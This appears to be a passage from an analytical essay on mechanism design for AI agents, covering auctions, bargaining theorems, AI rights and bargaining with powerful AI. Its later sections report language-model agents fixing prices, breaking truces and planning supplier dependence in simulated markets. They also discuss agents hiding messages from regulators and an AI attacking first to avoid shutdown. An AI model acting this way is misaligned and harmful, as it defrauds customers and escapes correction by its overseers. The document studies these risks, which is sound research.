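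These experiments used GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and other models of similar or lower ability, each playing a copy of itself. Current models would probably find more of the good deals, but it is less certain that they would share the gains as generously.

### A contract that causes crashes

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,535 scenarios that are closer to real dangers. Each has the structure of a simple game such as the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Fifteen models, playing against copies of themselves, reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61 percent of the time.

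Cobben and colleagues then described various arrangements in the prompt to six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, from 62 percent. Contracts raised it by only 3 points. In Chicken, contracts increased mutual crashes from 6 to 38 percent, because models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight on. Non-binding messages increased crashes to 26 percent.

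Contracts ranked first in CoopEval and last here because "contract" meant different things in the two settings. In CoopEval, a contract changed the payoff of each action. In the Chicken scenarios, drivers mainly learned from it what the other driver would do, and the best reply to a driver who swerves is to drive straight. If both drivers reason this way, they crash. A useful contract has to give each party a reason to do its own part.

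The mediator's success may also be fragile. In a prisoner's dilemma, a recommendation to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs, so an agent that follows it does so out of obedience rather than self-interest. A model trained harder to maximise its payoff might ignore the recommendation. CoopEval's mediator is more robust because it acts for the agents that delegate to it and doesn't cooperate with those that don't.

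### Good trades that no rules can save

Even agents that understand the rules perfectly will miss some good deals if their values are private. For example, when a protocol sets the price halfway between the buyer's stated maximum and the seller's stated minimum, each side may gain by misstating its figure.

A designer can remove the temptation to misreport by charging the buyer the seller's reported minimum and paying the seller the buyer's reported maximum. Neither party's report then affects its own price, so each does best by reporting honestly, as in a second-price auction. But if the buyer's true maximum is $80 and the seller's true minimum is $50, the buyer pays $50 and the seller receives $80. Someone else must supply the missing $30, which is the entire gain from the sale.

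Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no cleverer rule escapes this problem. They assume that each party knows its own value but only the probabilities of the other's, that the two values are independent, and that any value within each party's range is possible. If the ranges overlap, no mechanism can have all four of these properties:

- It is incentive compatible.
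- It is individually rational.
- It needs no money from outside.
- It makes every trade in which the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

The theorem covers haggling, escrow and every other way of bargaining because of an argument called the revelation principle. Any bargaining procedure could be replaced by a broker who asks the parties for their true values, works out the outcome their equilibrium strategies would have produced, and imposes it. If a party could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original procedure, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Any outcome the parties can reach by haggling in equilibrium can therefore also be reached by a mechanism in which they report their values truthfully.

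The size of the loss depends on the probabilities. Suppose both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best possible mechanism then makes a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. In equilibrium, the prices are:

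seller's price = (2/3) × seller's value + 1/4

buyer's price = (2/3) × buyer's value + 1/12

When values range from $0 to $100, a buyer who values the bicycle at $80 offers $61.67, and a seller who values it at $50 asks for $58.33. They trade at $60. If the buyer valued it at $70, she would offer only $55, which is less than the seller asks, and a sale worth $20 to the two of them would fail.

To find the total loss, write d for the buyer's value minus the seller's. For positive d, the probability density is 1 − d, so the average gains are:

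all worthwhile trades: ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 0 to 1 = 1/6

best mechanism: ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

The best mechanism therefore secures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 percent. It misses 7/16 of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the least to gain. A simpler rule, a fixed price of 1/2 that both sides can take or leave, secures 75 percent. For agents that get confused by complicated rules, the fixed price may be the sensible choice despite securing 9 percentage points less.

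Other probabilities can make the loss worse, but *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best mechanism always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee holds in every case. Earlier work had placed the worst case between 32 and 74 percent of those gains.

The problem also shrinks as markets grow. According to *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), a method called trade reduction keeps at least 1 − 1/k of the gains when there are k profitable trades. Suppose four buyers value a bicycle at $90, $80, $70 and $60, and four sellers at $20, $30, $40 and $50. The marketplace drops the least profitable pair, the $60 buyer and the $50 seller, and uses their figures as prices. The other three buyers pay $60, the other three sellers receive $50, and the marketplace keeps the difference. Nobody who trades sets their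 own price, so nobody gains by lying. The three sales create $150 of the possible $160 in gains. With 100 profitable trades, the loss is at most 1 percent.

AI agents couldn't avoid the theorem by using secure hardware to prove their values to each other. The hardware could show the limit that a buyer typed into her agent, but not that she would refuse to pay more, because she has the same reason to mislead her agent as she had to mislead the seller.

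The theorem doesn't imply that any accepted deal is harmful, so it is compatible with most of the third premise. Losing the least valuable sales is tolerable when the goods are bicycles. Failing to agree is more worrying when the deal is a truce between two powerful parties, each unsure how much the other would concede, because they may then fight.

### One bidder under many names

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is the standard extension of the second-price auction from one item to several. It gives the items to the combination of bidders with the highest total bids, and each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. Bidding truthfully is still each bidder's best strategy, as long as each bids under only one name.

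Suppose a marketplace is selling two loading bays. A haulier would pay $80 for the pair but nothing for a single bay, and a rival values the pair at $50. The mechanism charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because it took part, according to their bids. If both bid honestly, the haulier wins and pays $50. But the rival can register twice and bid $80 for one bay under each name. These bids total $160, so both names win. Without the first name, the other bidders could have had bays worth $80 to them, according to their bids. With it, they still get $80 of value, because the second name wins a bay for which it bid $80. The first name therefore pays nothing, and neither does the second, by the same calculation. The rival gets both bays for free, and the haulier, who valued them more, gets neither.

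In *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) identified this fraud at a time when bidders used a second email address as a false name. They also proved that no auction of this kind can both resist false names and always give the items to those who value them most. The single-item auction does not have this weakness, because an extra bid can only raise the price the bidder pays.

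AI agents make false names more convincing, since each name can belong to a working agent with its own history and writing style. CoopEval had agents choose a contract or mediator by vote, and in such a vote copies could outvote the real participants.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), which studies AI agents that supply evidence, gives a reason to doubt that a marketplace can spot copies by how alike they are. Two identical reports may come from independent observations, and two very different ones may be rewordings of the same observation, so no test that looks only at the reports can always tell these cases apart. Bids are likely to be at least as hard to judge because they contain less information.

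Designers can instead accept some inefficiency. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes an auction that is incentive compatible and individually rational even when bidders can use several names. It does not guarantee that the items go to whoever values them most, but in simulations it did better than always selling everything as one bundle.

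The other answer is to check identities. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) distinguishes principals, the real economic actors, from the identities that appear in a mechanism. An identity system has to connect the two, for example by linking every agent to a verified person or company, so that fifty agents working for one shop count as one bidder. A zero-knowledge proof could show that an agent has a registered principal who isn't already bidding in the same auction, without revealing the principal's name. A firm could still gain extra identities by setting up subsidiaries, so the register would have to record who controls whom.

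Identity checks work less well for the book's other case, AI systems that act for themselves. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that people can copy, branch and fine-tune such systems, so it is unclear where one agent ends and another begins. If a system makes two copies of itself and trains one of them further, a marketplace would have to decide whether to count them as one bidder or two. Counting them as one could deny a bid to an agent with its own aims, but counting them as two would reward copying.

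### An auctioneer who cheats

The theory usually assumes that whoever runs a mechanism follows its rules. In the bicycle auction, the auctioneer sees sealed bids of $80, $70 and $60. He can tell the winner that the second-highest bid was $79 and collect $79 instead of $70. The winner can't check, and the losers never learn the price.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a mechanism credible if the auctioneer does best by following the rules, even when he could break them without any single bidder noticing. They studied auctions that maximise the seller's revenue and charge only winners, with bidders whose private values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Among these, the only credible auction with a single round of bids is the first-price auction. Because the winner pays its own bid, the auctioneer can't raise the price by lying about other bids. But bidders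 no longer do best by bidding their true values, so an agent with a limit of $80 should bid less and has to guess how much less.

In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder remains. This is the only auction that is both strategy-proof, meaning that honest bidding is the best policy, and credible, meaning that the auctioneer has no reason to cheat. If he invents a rival to push the price from $70 to $79, the real bidder may drop out and leave him with no sale. A designer can therefore have any two of three properties: a single round, honest bidding and an auctioneer with no reason to cheat.

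Many rounds of bidding are a nuisance for people, but software can complete thousands in seconds, so ascending auctions should usually be practical for agents. The case for them is even stronger when the seller has private information about her own costs. According to *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025), even the best first-price auction is then no longer credible, but the English (ascending) auction still can be.

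A marketplace could also use secure computing to run a second-price auction inside sealed hardware that releases only the winner and the price. The auctioneer could still enter a fake bid, but he couldn't see the real bids first. A fake bid of $75 would then work like a secret minimum price, and he would lose the sale if nobody bid more.

Similar doubts apply to mediators and to the judges that interpret contracts. In the experiments by Wyse and colleagues, a language model accurately interpreted the agreements written in ordinary language, but nobody in that game tried to corrupt it. In a real market, a party could hide a prompt injection in the contract, or the judge's owner could favour its own customers. Akbarpour and Li's results cover only auctions and don't show how to keep such a judge impartial.

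### Agents that do not fit the theory

Mechanism design takes each party's preferences as fixed, but a language model's can change with the wording of its prompt. Suppose an agent values a bicycle at $80 when the listing calls it "vintage" and at $60 when the listing calls it "used". Even if the agent reports both figures honestly, the seller can raise its bid without cheating in the auction, by rewriting the listing. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, proves that standard truthful auctions fail for agents whose valuations depend on their prompts, though other kinds of mechanism may still work.

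When Cobben and colleagues added explicit numerical payoffs to their prisoner's dilemma and Chicken scenarios, the share of best outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, and the models chose the equilibrium moves more often. With the story removed, models chose the selfish move in the prisoner's dilemma 91 percent of the time. Perrault and Wilder likewise found that reframing a task could dramatically change current models' behaviour. An arrangement that works under one wording therefore needs testing under others.

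Someone can also edit an agent's preferences on purpose. A buyer who would pay $80 might train her agent to be truly unwilling to pay more than $60. Under the halfway rule, the agent honestly reports $60 and she gets a lower price. In a second-price auction she gains nothing, because the edit has the same effect as bidding too low. This is another reason to use strategy-proof rules where they are available.

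The theory also assumes that the rules list everything the parties can do. A bidder in a second-price auction is supposed to submit a number. A real agent might also flood a rival's inbox until the deadline passes, bribe the rival to stay away, or use the marketplace's own contracts to make a threat. Suppose three agents value an item at $80, $70 and $60. If the $80 bidder keeps the $70 bidder out, the price falls from $70 to $60. Both remaining agents have bid honestly, but the attacker has gained $10 at the seller's expense and deprived the rival of a fair chance.

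Models look for ways around the rules when a game gives them an incentive to, as they did in Fig's text-based games. Good rules therefore depend on access controls that keep agents to the permitted moves, which supports the proposal's decision to put security first.

### Institutions around the agents

Some researchers conclude that agents need something closer to government than to an auction. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that agents can each be well aligned and still produce unsafe results together, for example by overusing shared computing power, databases or open-source code. They want researchers to study groups of agents as governed systems, borrowing from the sanctions, norms and policies of human societes. They also want people to have a say in the institutions' values as long as people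 bear the consequences. Their proposal is so far a research agenda without results of its own.

Tewolde more modestly suggests a "mechanism card" for every arrangement, listing what it requires, what it guarantees, how the tested version worked, and which safety failures the testers saw. A card for contracts could include both their high score in CoopEval and the crashes in Chicken. Perrault and Wilder add that testers should find out why agents cooperate. An agent that helps a copy of itself because they share a goal may stop when their goals diverge, while one that cares about the copy for its own sake may continue.

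Institutions also complicate the proposal's requirement that dealing be voluntary. In CoopEval's public goods game, each of three players can keep 1 or contribute it, and each contribution gives every player 1/2. If all three contribute, each gets 1.5, compared with 1 if none do. A contract that takes effect only if all three sign works well, because any two players would gain nothing by contributing without the third.

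With ten players and the same payoffs, each gets 5 if all contribute. If nine go ahead without the tenth, they still get 4.5 each, and the tenth gets 5.5, so it does best to stay out if it expects the others to proceed. The nine could insist that all ten sign, but a single hostile or faulty agent could then block the deal for everyone. Human societies often solve this problem with compulsory taxes. An institution with the power to tax could make the tenth player contribute, but that player would no longer be free to refuse.

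## Whether weaker parties can keep refusing and still have something to trade

In the ten-player public goods game, the tenth player can stay out of the contract because the rules give the other nine no way to take its contribution by force. Outside a game, someone has to stop others from taking what a party refuses to give. The party also needs something to trade, or nobody will bother to deal with it. People facing far more capable AI systems might have neither this protection nor anything to trade.

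### Many powers that check each other

Duettmann and her co-authors rely on there being many parties. If each is small compared with the rest of the world, an attacker faces everyone else at once. The idea is older than their book. The Foresight Institute chapter on AI notes that Eric Drexler suggested in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that AI systems could control other AI systems, much as institutions already control institutions. For physical dangers, Duettmann and her co-authors propose an "active shield", a network of watchers who also watch one another.

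They concede that this can fail if one party grows nearly as large as all the others combined. Suppose one power has 45 units of military strength and eleven others have 5 each. Together the eleven have 55, enough to stop it, but if two stay out, the remaining nine can only match it. Each would rather leave the fighting to the others, and the large power can buy off two of them. If there were twenty powers with 5 units each, an attacker would face 95 units from the other nineteen, and a few absentees would hardly matter.

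Checks among the powerful also don't necessarily protect the weak. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance of power among themselves partly by dividing up Poland. AI systems could likewise keep the peace with each other at people's expense. The paper itself warns that AI agents may "out-cooperate" humans because they can make more binding commitments.

### One guard for everyone

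*«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* collects statements by the researcher davidad (David Dalrymple), who wants AI systems to defend boundaries. In 2022 he proposed giving this job to a single "night-watchman", an AI system that could overpower anyone but would provide only basic security to its citizens, both humans and AI systems. Everyone could then have an AI system of their own, because the night-watchman would stop them from going to war.

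He also sketched what the night-watchman would try to maximise, which is the lowest score among its citizens. A citizen's score falls below zero if others violate the citizen's boundaries or if the citizen lacks a basic share of natural resources. If two citizens score 0 and a third scores −5, the result is −5, and helping the first two can't raise it. Like *Gaming the future*, this avoids setting one party's gains against another's losses. Oddly, it also ranks three citizens at −4 above two at 0 and one at −5.

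A guard of this kind would act against threats such as violence and pandemics, but not against many other problems, such as cancer, which grows inside a person's own boundary. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a published dialogue, davidad points out that an overzealous guard might stop a surgeon from operating on a patient who has consented. Critch's broader idea, boundary protocols, would allow for consent, but davidad did not yet see how to work out the mathematics. He also agrees that clean air and water would probably need separate rules.

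Davidad concedes that if the night-watchman ever broke down, everything would be lost. Even a very reliable one would be a serious risk in the long run. If it had a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a century and a 63 percent chance over a thousand years.

Mutual checks can fail gradually, which gives the other powers time to react. A night-watchman would be a singleton, with the dangers that *Gaming the future* warns about. However, it would protect even a citizen whom no other power had any reason to defend, which mutual checks don't do.

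Neyman (2025) independently arrived at a very similar proposal in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, while considering what people should do with a superintelligent AI system if they can align it. It is far from certain that they can. A night-watchman needs a simpler goal than "human values", but it still has to have the right one.

### Whether defences can hold

Enforcement would matter less if people and power stations could each withstand an attack without help. Researchers at the think tank RAND suggest that practical safeguards could protect critical infrastructure even from a superintelligent attacker. Their examples include disconnecting computers from networks, limiting how much data can get out, and requiring several people to act together to bypass a control.

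Critics reply that human attackers have already defeated several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for example, got into an Iranian nuclear facility whose computers were not connected to the internet. A single forged order might also fool everyone guarding a control.

Defenders also have far too much to protect. An attacker could use weapons, water supplies, food, nuclear power stations or hacked cars, and it might need only one. Killing one percent of the population might frighten the rest into submission. Securing all of this could take years, and many decision-makers still doubt that they need to start. They also can't prepare for weapons nobody has thought of, just as a defence planner in 1900 could not have prepared for the atomic bomb.

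Access controls can hold against a program of any intelligence, but nobody can isolate a human body that way, because people have to breathe and eat. Defences alone are therefore unlikely to be enough against a far stronger AI system, though they may make an attack difficult enough that a system only somewhat stronger would do better to trade.

### Why a stronger party might still trade

A stronger party may want to trade even if it is better at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant takes a full hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant even though she is faster. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage, because the accountant gives up less by doing the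 job.

An AI system can gain by paying a person to do work that it could do faster itself. Suppose an hour of its computing time is worth $1,000 when spent on research. It could use that hour to control robots that repair ten servers, so each repair costs it $100 in lost research. A person needs an hour for one repair and could otherwise earn $20. Any price between $20 and $100 benefits both, and at $60 each gains $40. If the AI system becomes ten times better at research but no better at repairs, each repair will cost it $1,000 in lost research, so it can afford to pay the person even more.

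Wages may still not rise in practice. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy of fourteen people in which AI firms start to compete with them. When the AI matched average human ability, all fourteen people kept their jobs in one of the markets studied, but specialists' wages fell by 30 percent and coordinators' by 46 percent. People can remain worth hiring even when AI is much more capable, but only if their pay still covers their outside option. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the human advantage "precarious". It predicts that people will remain useful for a while in checking AI systems' work, since mistakes can create legal liability, and in deciding what the systems should aim for.

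### When the land is worth more than the worker

People need land and energy to live, and the stronger party may want these too. Suppose the person in the example does eight repairs a day. The AI system would pay at most $800 for them, and if it pays $60 each, it gains $320 a day. But it could also cover the land that houses and feeds her with solar panels. What happens depends on how much the land is worth to it:

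| | Land worth $50 a day to the AI system | Land worth $2,000 a day to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Most it would pay for her day's work | $800 | $800 |
| Its gain from hiring her at $60 a repair | $320 | $320 |
| Its gain from using her land itself | $50 | $2,000 |
| Can she outbid it for the land? | Yes | No |

In the second case, she still has a comparative advantage in repairs, but they don't earn her enough to live on. If she is a tenant, the AI system will outbid her for the land. If she owns it, she can refuse to sell or lease it out for $2,000 a day, though a similar plot elsewhere may cost just as much. An AI system free to use force would gain $2,000 a day by taking the land and lose only $320 in trade. She therefore most needs others to respect her refusal when her work no longer gives them a reason to.

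Cheap computing could have a similar effect. If the AI system can buy an extra hour of computing for $5, a repair costs it only 50 cents, so it has no reason to pay a person more than that, and no one could live on that rate. This is a strong objection to relying on comparative advantage, because AI systems can copy themselves, while employers can't create more human workers.

Salib and Goldstein reply that copies still need chips and electricity. If chips are scarce, trade may continue, because people don't need AI chips to survive and an AI system can save its chips by hiring people. If energy is scarce, people compete with the AI system for it. Suppose the system uses one unit of energy per repair, while a person needs an hour for the same repair and uses three units to stay alive during it. Hiring her would waste two units. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system would have good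 reason to take the energy and let people starve. They hope that a very capable system might end the shortage by developing fusion power, leaving chips as the main limit.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic that a misaligned superintelligence would not take everything. The paper considers three cases, each worse for people than the one before. If people could flee to rival AI systems, those systems would compete for them by taking less. A single system that ruled everyone would have an incentive to leave people enough to keep producing, as a sensible autocrat does. Even a system with no long-term stake in people might trade on credit instead of stealing, because people could withhold what they had not yet produced.

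All three arguments require people to produce enough of something the AI system wants to outweigh the value of their land. People would survive under the autocrat, but they would have no right to refuse his taxes, so this wouldn't be voluntary trade.

### What orangutans have to sell

The critic who worried that people would accept bad trades also points out that voluntary exchange has been good for humans but not for orangutans. Orangutans can do things that people can't, but this hasn't earned them a place in the economy. Similarly, the best chess player is now a computer working without human help. Comparative advantage doesn't help people there, because the computer's only task is to find the best move. It has no minor tasks to hand over, and a person can't improve on its choice.

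*Gaming the future* gives two answers. One is that people treat animals so badly because no system of voluntary dealing exists between species, while humans can still set up boundaries with the AI systems they create. This is somewhat persuasive. If orangutans owned their forests and courts enforced their rights, palm oil companies would have to make them an offer or leave them alone. But orangutans would depend on others to enforce those rights, and they couldn't judge the offers.

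The other answer is that two kinds of mind that evolved separately can gain from their differences. The authors say that animals enrich human lives by being so unlike people, and that an AI system that was better at everything might still find human complexity useful. That may be true, but the AI system might need only a few people for this, or a detailed record of them. Many people value orangutans for being different, but that hasn't saved most of the orangutans' forests. The authors also suggest using new technology to make people more capable, which seems more promising because people would then have more to offer.

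### Rights that could make trade worth more than war

Under current law, AI systems are the ones that can't refuse. Their owners may retrain or delete them, and the police and courts would support the owners. Salib and Goldstein argue that a capable AI system with unwanted goals would therefore expect its owner to shut it down. This would give it a reason to attack first, and people would have the same reason to attack it. They model the situation as a game between people and AI systems:

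| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only under some conditions. People might then exploit the AI (make it work mainly for them) without destroying it, with payoffs of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for themselves. The AI prefers this to a war that would give it 1,000, and people prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work, because people would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to stop it from attacking and would keep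 less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue those who damage them (tort rights). Courts could enforce many small trades, such as computing time in return for a vaccine, but they couldn't enforce a peace contract between people and AI systems, because no court would remain after a successful attack. Property rights would let an AI system keep what it earned. If it had no tort rights, people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

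In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade earns each side 3, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. They say that if the parties care less about later gains, they generally just need more trades. But more trades can outweigh a successful attack only if the value of each gain falls by less than 0.06 percent from one trade to the next. If it falls by 0.1 percent, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000.

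Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that, as in other repeated games, trade must also have no known end date. If both sides expected human work to become worthless by a certain year, peace could break down long before then.

Even if trade is worth more than a successful attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, so each side has to trust the other enough. Write V for the value of peaceful trade to each side and q for the probability that the other side will choose peace. Peace is the better choice if:

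V × q > 5,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − q), or q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

If V is 6,000, a side should choose peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If V is 20,000, a likelihood of just over 6 percent is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights would itself build trust by signalling that people intended to cooperate.

Both sides have another reason to compromise because war destroys resources. In one example, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would gain from any peaceful split that gives each more than 40 percent. But suppose the AI has a 95 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2 percent. The AI would then expect about 93 percent from fighting, so people could hope for at most about 7 percent in a peaceful deal.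 That might still make them rich if AI has greatly enlarged the economy, but they would have very little bargaining power.

The history of trade somewhat supports the model. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But those studies concern human groups, which can't copy themselves or quickly replace the other side's workers.

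Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power. People can control weaker ones anyway. A system strong enough to win a war with almost no losses, and with nothing to gain from trade, would attack whether or not it had rights. Rights could make things worse if a moderately powerful system used its earnings to become that strong. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems the right to improve or copy themselves freely, or to keep their activities private. They also think people should invest in defences, possibly including a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI system took over. These limits need an enforcer, so rights for AI systems don't remove the need for mutual checks or a guard.

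### Whether people can join the largest bargains

In 2023, Davidad listed as a core problem of AI safety that "humans cannot be first-class parties to a superintelligence values handshake". A values handshake is a deal in which AI systems with different goals agree to pursue a compromise between those goals instead of fighting. To rely on such a deal, each side needs to know that the other will keep it. AI systems might check this by reading each other's code, but a person can't offer her mind for inspection and probably couldn't follow a proof about an AI's code.

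In the dialogue about boundaries, davidad raises the related worry that an AI system able to model a person's mind in enough detail may see her as a non-player character, a video game figure that just follows a script. It would then not need to negotiate with her, because it could predict what she would do. He suggests using boundaries to identify people, then requiring the AI system to treat each one as a player in a cooperative game. But he says he hasn't thought much about this idea.

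Salib and Goldstein's small trades avoid some of these problems, because a person buying a vaccine only needs a court that will enforce the sale. Davidad is concerned with deals that no human court could enforce. He would keep superintelligent systems out of such negotiations. People would confine the system and take from it only plans for limited tasks over a limited time. They would use a plan only if they could verify that it met safety criteria, including respect for human boundaries. This approach wouldn't depend on the system caring about people or on people having anything to sell it. But they would have to keep the system confined even if it was much better at escaping than they were at containing it.

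## Whether many mutually beneficial deals add up to a safe outcome

A deal can benefit everyone who makes it and still harm people who had no part in it. The proposal's fourth premise, that a world of voluntary, mutually beneficial deals is safe, can therefore fail even if people keep the power to refuse and still have something to trade.

### A cartel built from voluntary deals

Suppose two shops sell the same bicycle, which costs each of them $50. To keep things simple, they can charge either $60 or $80. At $60, 100 people a month buy one, and at $80 only 60 do. Customers go to the cheaper shop and divide equally if the prices match. These are the monthly profits:

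| | Second shop charges $60 | Second shop charges $80 |
|---|---|---|
| **First shop charges $60** | $500 each | first $1,000, second $0 |
| **First shop charges $80** | first $0, second $1,000 | $900 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but customers benefit when the shops fail to cooperate. If the shops' agents agree on $80, each shop earns $900 instead of $500. Sixty customers pay $20 more, or $1,200 in total. Another 40 would have bought at $60 and now go without. If the bicycle is worth $70 to them on average, together they lose another $400. So customers lose $1,600 and the shops gain $800.

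Everyone has followed the proposal's rule. The agreement benefits both shops. A customer who pays $80 values the bicycle at least that much, so her agent has no reason to refuse. Nobody has tampered with any software or made a threat. *Gaming the future* calls a change Pareto-preferred only if nobody prefers the earlier situation. The shops' agreement fails that test because the customers prefer the earlier situation. But each agent checks only its own deals, and nobody asks the customers about the agreement.

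The tools that help honest traders cooperate also help the cartel. Suppose each shop will respond to any undercutting by charging $60 from then on. Write δ for the chance that the market continues for another month. Keeping to the agreement pays if:

900/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,000 + 500δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.2

A new shop could break the cartel by charging $60, which is the usual reason for trusting open markets, or it could join. With three members, each earns $600 a month and the agreement holds only if δ is at least 0.6, so a larger cartel is harder to sustain. A smart contract removes that weakness if each member deposits $500 and forfeits it for charging less than $80. Undercutting then brings only $500, less than the $600 from keeping to the agreement, so the cartel holds even if the shops compete for just one month.

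Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, which gives customers some protection. But a smart contract can enforce such an agreement without a court, and secure computation could make the agreement harder to discover.

### Prices above the competitive level

Language models can arrive at high prices without any such agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. The instructions told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating with or punishing a rival. The agents couldn't send messages and weren't told that their competitor was a program. Each received the prices and its own sales from up to 100 past rounds, and left notes for itself.

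The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that profit came first, while the other pointed out that a firm usually sells more by pricing below its competitor. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the prompt that stressed profit led to higher ones, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose, and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write such a prompt without meaning to join a cartel. Asking the model wouldn't warn her, since ChatGPT, when asked, said it would not help sellers collude.

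To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of these runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning to avoid price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so avoiding price wars was at least part of the cause. In February 2026 they repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, and again found prices above the competitive level.

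High prices alone don't prove that anyone is enforcing a cartel. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested for enforcement by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and comparing how its rival behaved in the two versions. Of nine models that were prompted but not specially trained, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched the cut almost exactly, whereas a firm interested only in its immediate profit would have matched less than half of it. But only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions looked like a successful cartel. Its prices averaged above the monopoly level, and the firms made only 27 percent of the extra profit available.

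Customers pay the same high price whether or not anyone enforces it, but the remedy differs. A competitor can undercut an unenforced price and keep the gain, while ending an enforced one may require a regulator. Competition law may not cover either case, since it targets agreements between people.

Tran and Yu's training experiments are more troubling for the proposal. They trained a small model against a rival that set prices by tit-for-tat, and the model learned to keep its price at the monopoly level. Tit-for-tat protects an agent from exploitation, but in a market it also teaches competitors not to cut prices. When trained against a rival that undercut it, the model learned to match the cuts. Copies of that model then enforced high prices on each other in four of nine training runs, though only against large cuts.

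Communication and shared information make collusion easier. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, and less under regulatory oversight. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other or sees less market data. An agent that can't see its rival's past prices can't tell when the rival has cheated, so it can't credibly threaten punishment. Tools that let agents verify each other's conduct would remove that obstacle to collusion.

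Regulators can't rely on reading what the agents write. In one experiment covered by the survey, the model whose written reasoning best reflected its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. Agents may also be able to hide messages inside ordinary ones.

Customers can suffer even when competitors don't collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work in which platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that together take advantage of shopping agents' biases. For example, an agent that always accepts the first offer would be easy to exploit.

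Nearly all this evidence comes from simulations. Delta Air Lines has said it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but pricing by language models is too recent to have produced much public data. The simulations show that agents can reach these prices on their own, but not how often they do so in real markets.

### Simulated businesses that fix prices

Agents running a whole business have more ways to collude. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there.

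Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices in the Arena. In the company's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The competitor could have gained from every delivery and still lost its independence.

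TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed collusive schemes even after recognising that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It also broke 11 truces with its competitors. If those truces were keeping prices up, breaking them benefited customers, and a contract with a deposit would have prevented Opus 5 from doing so.

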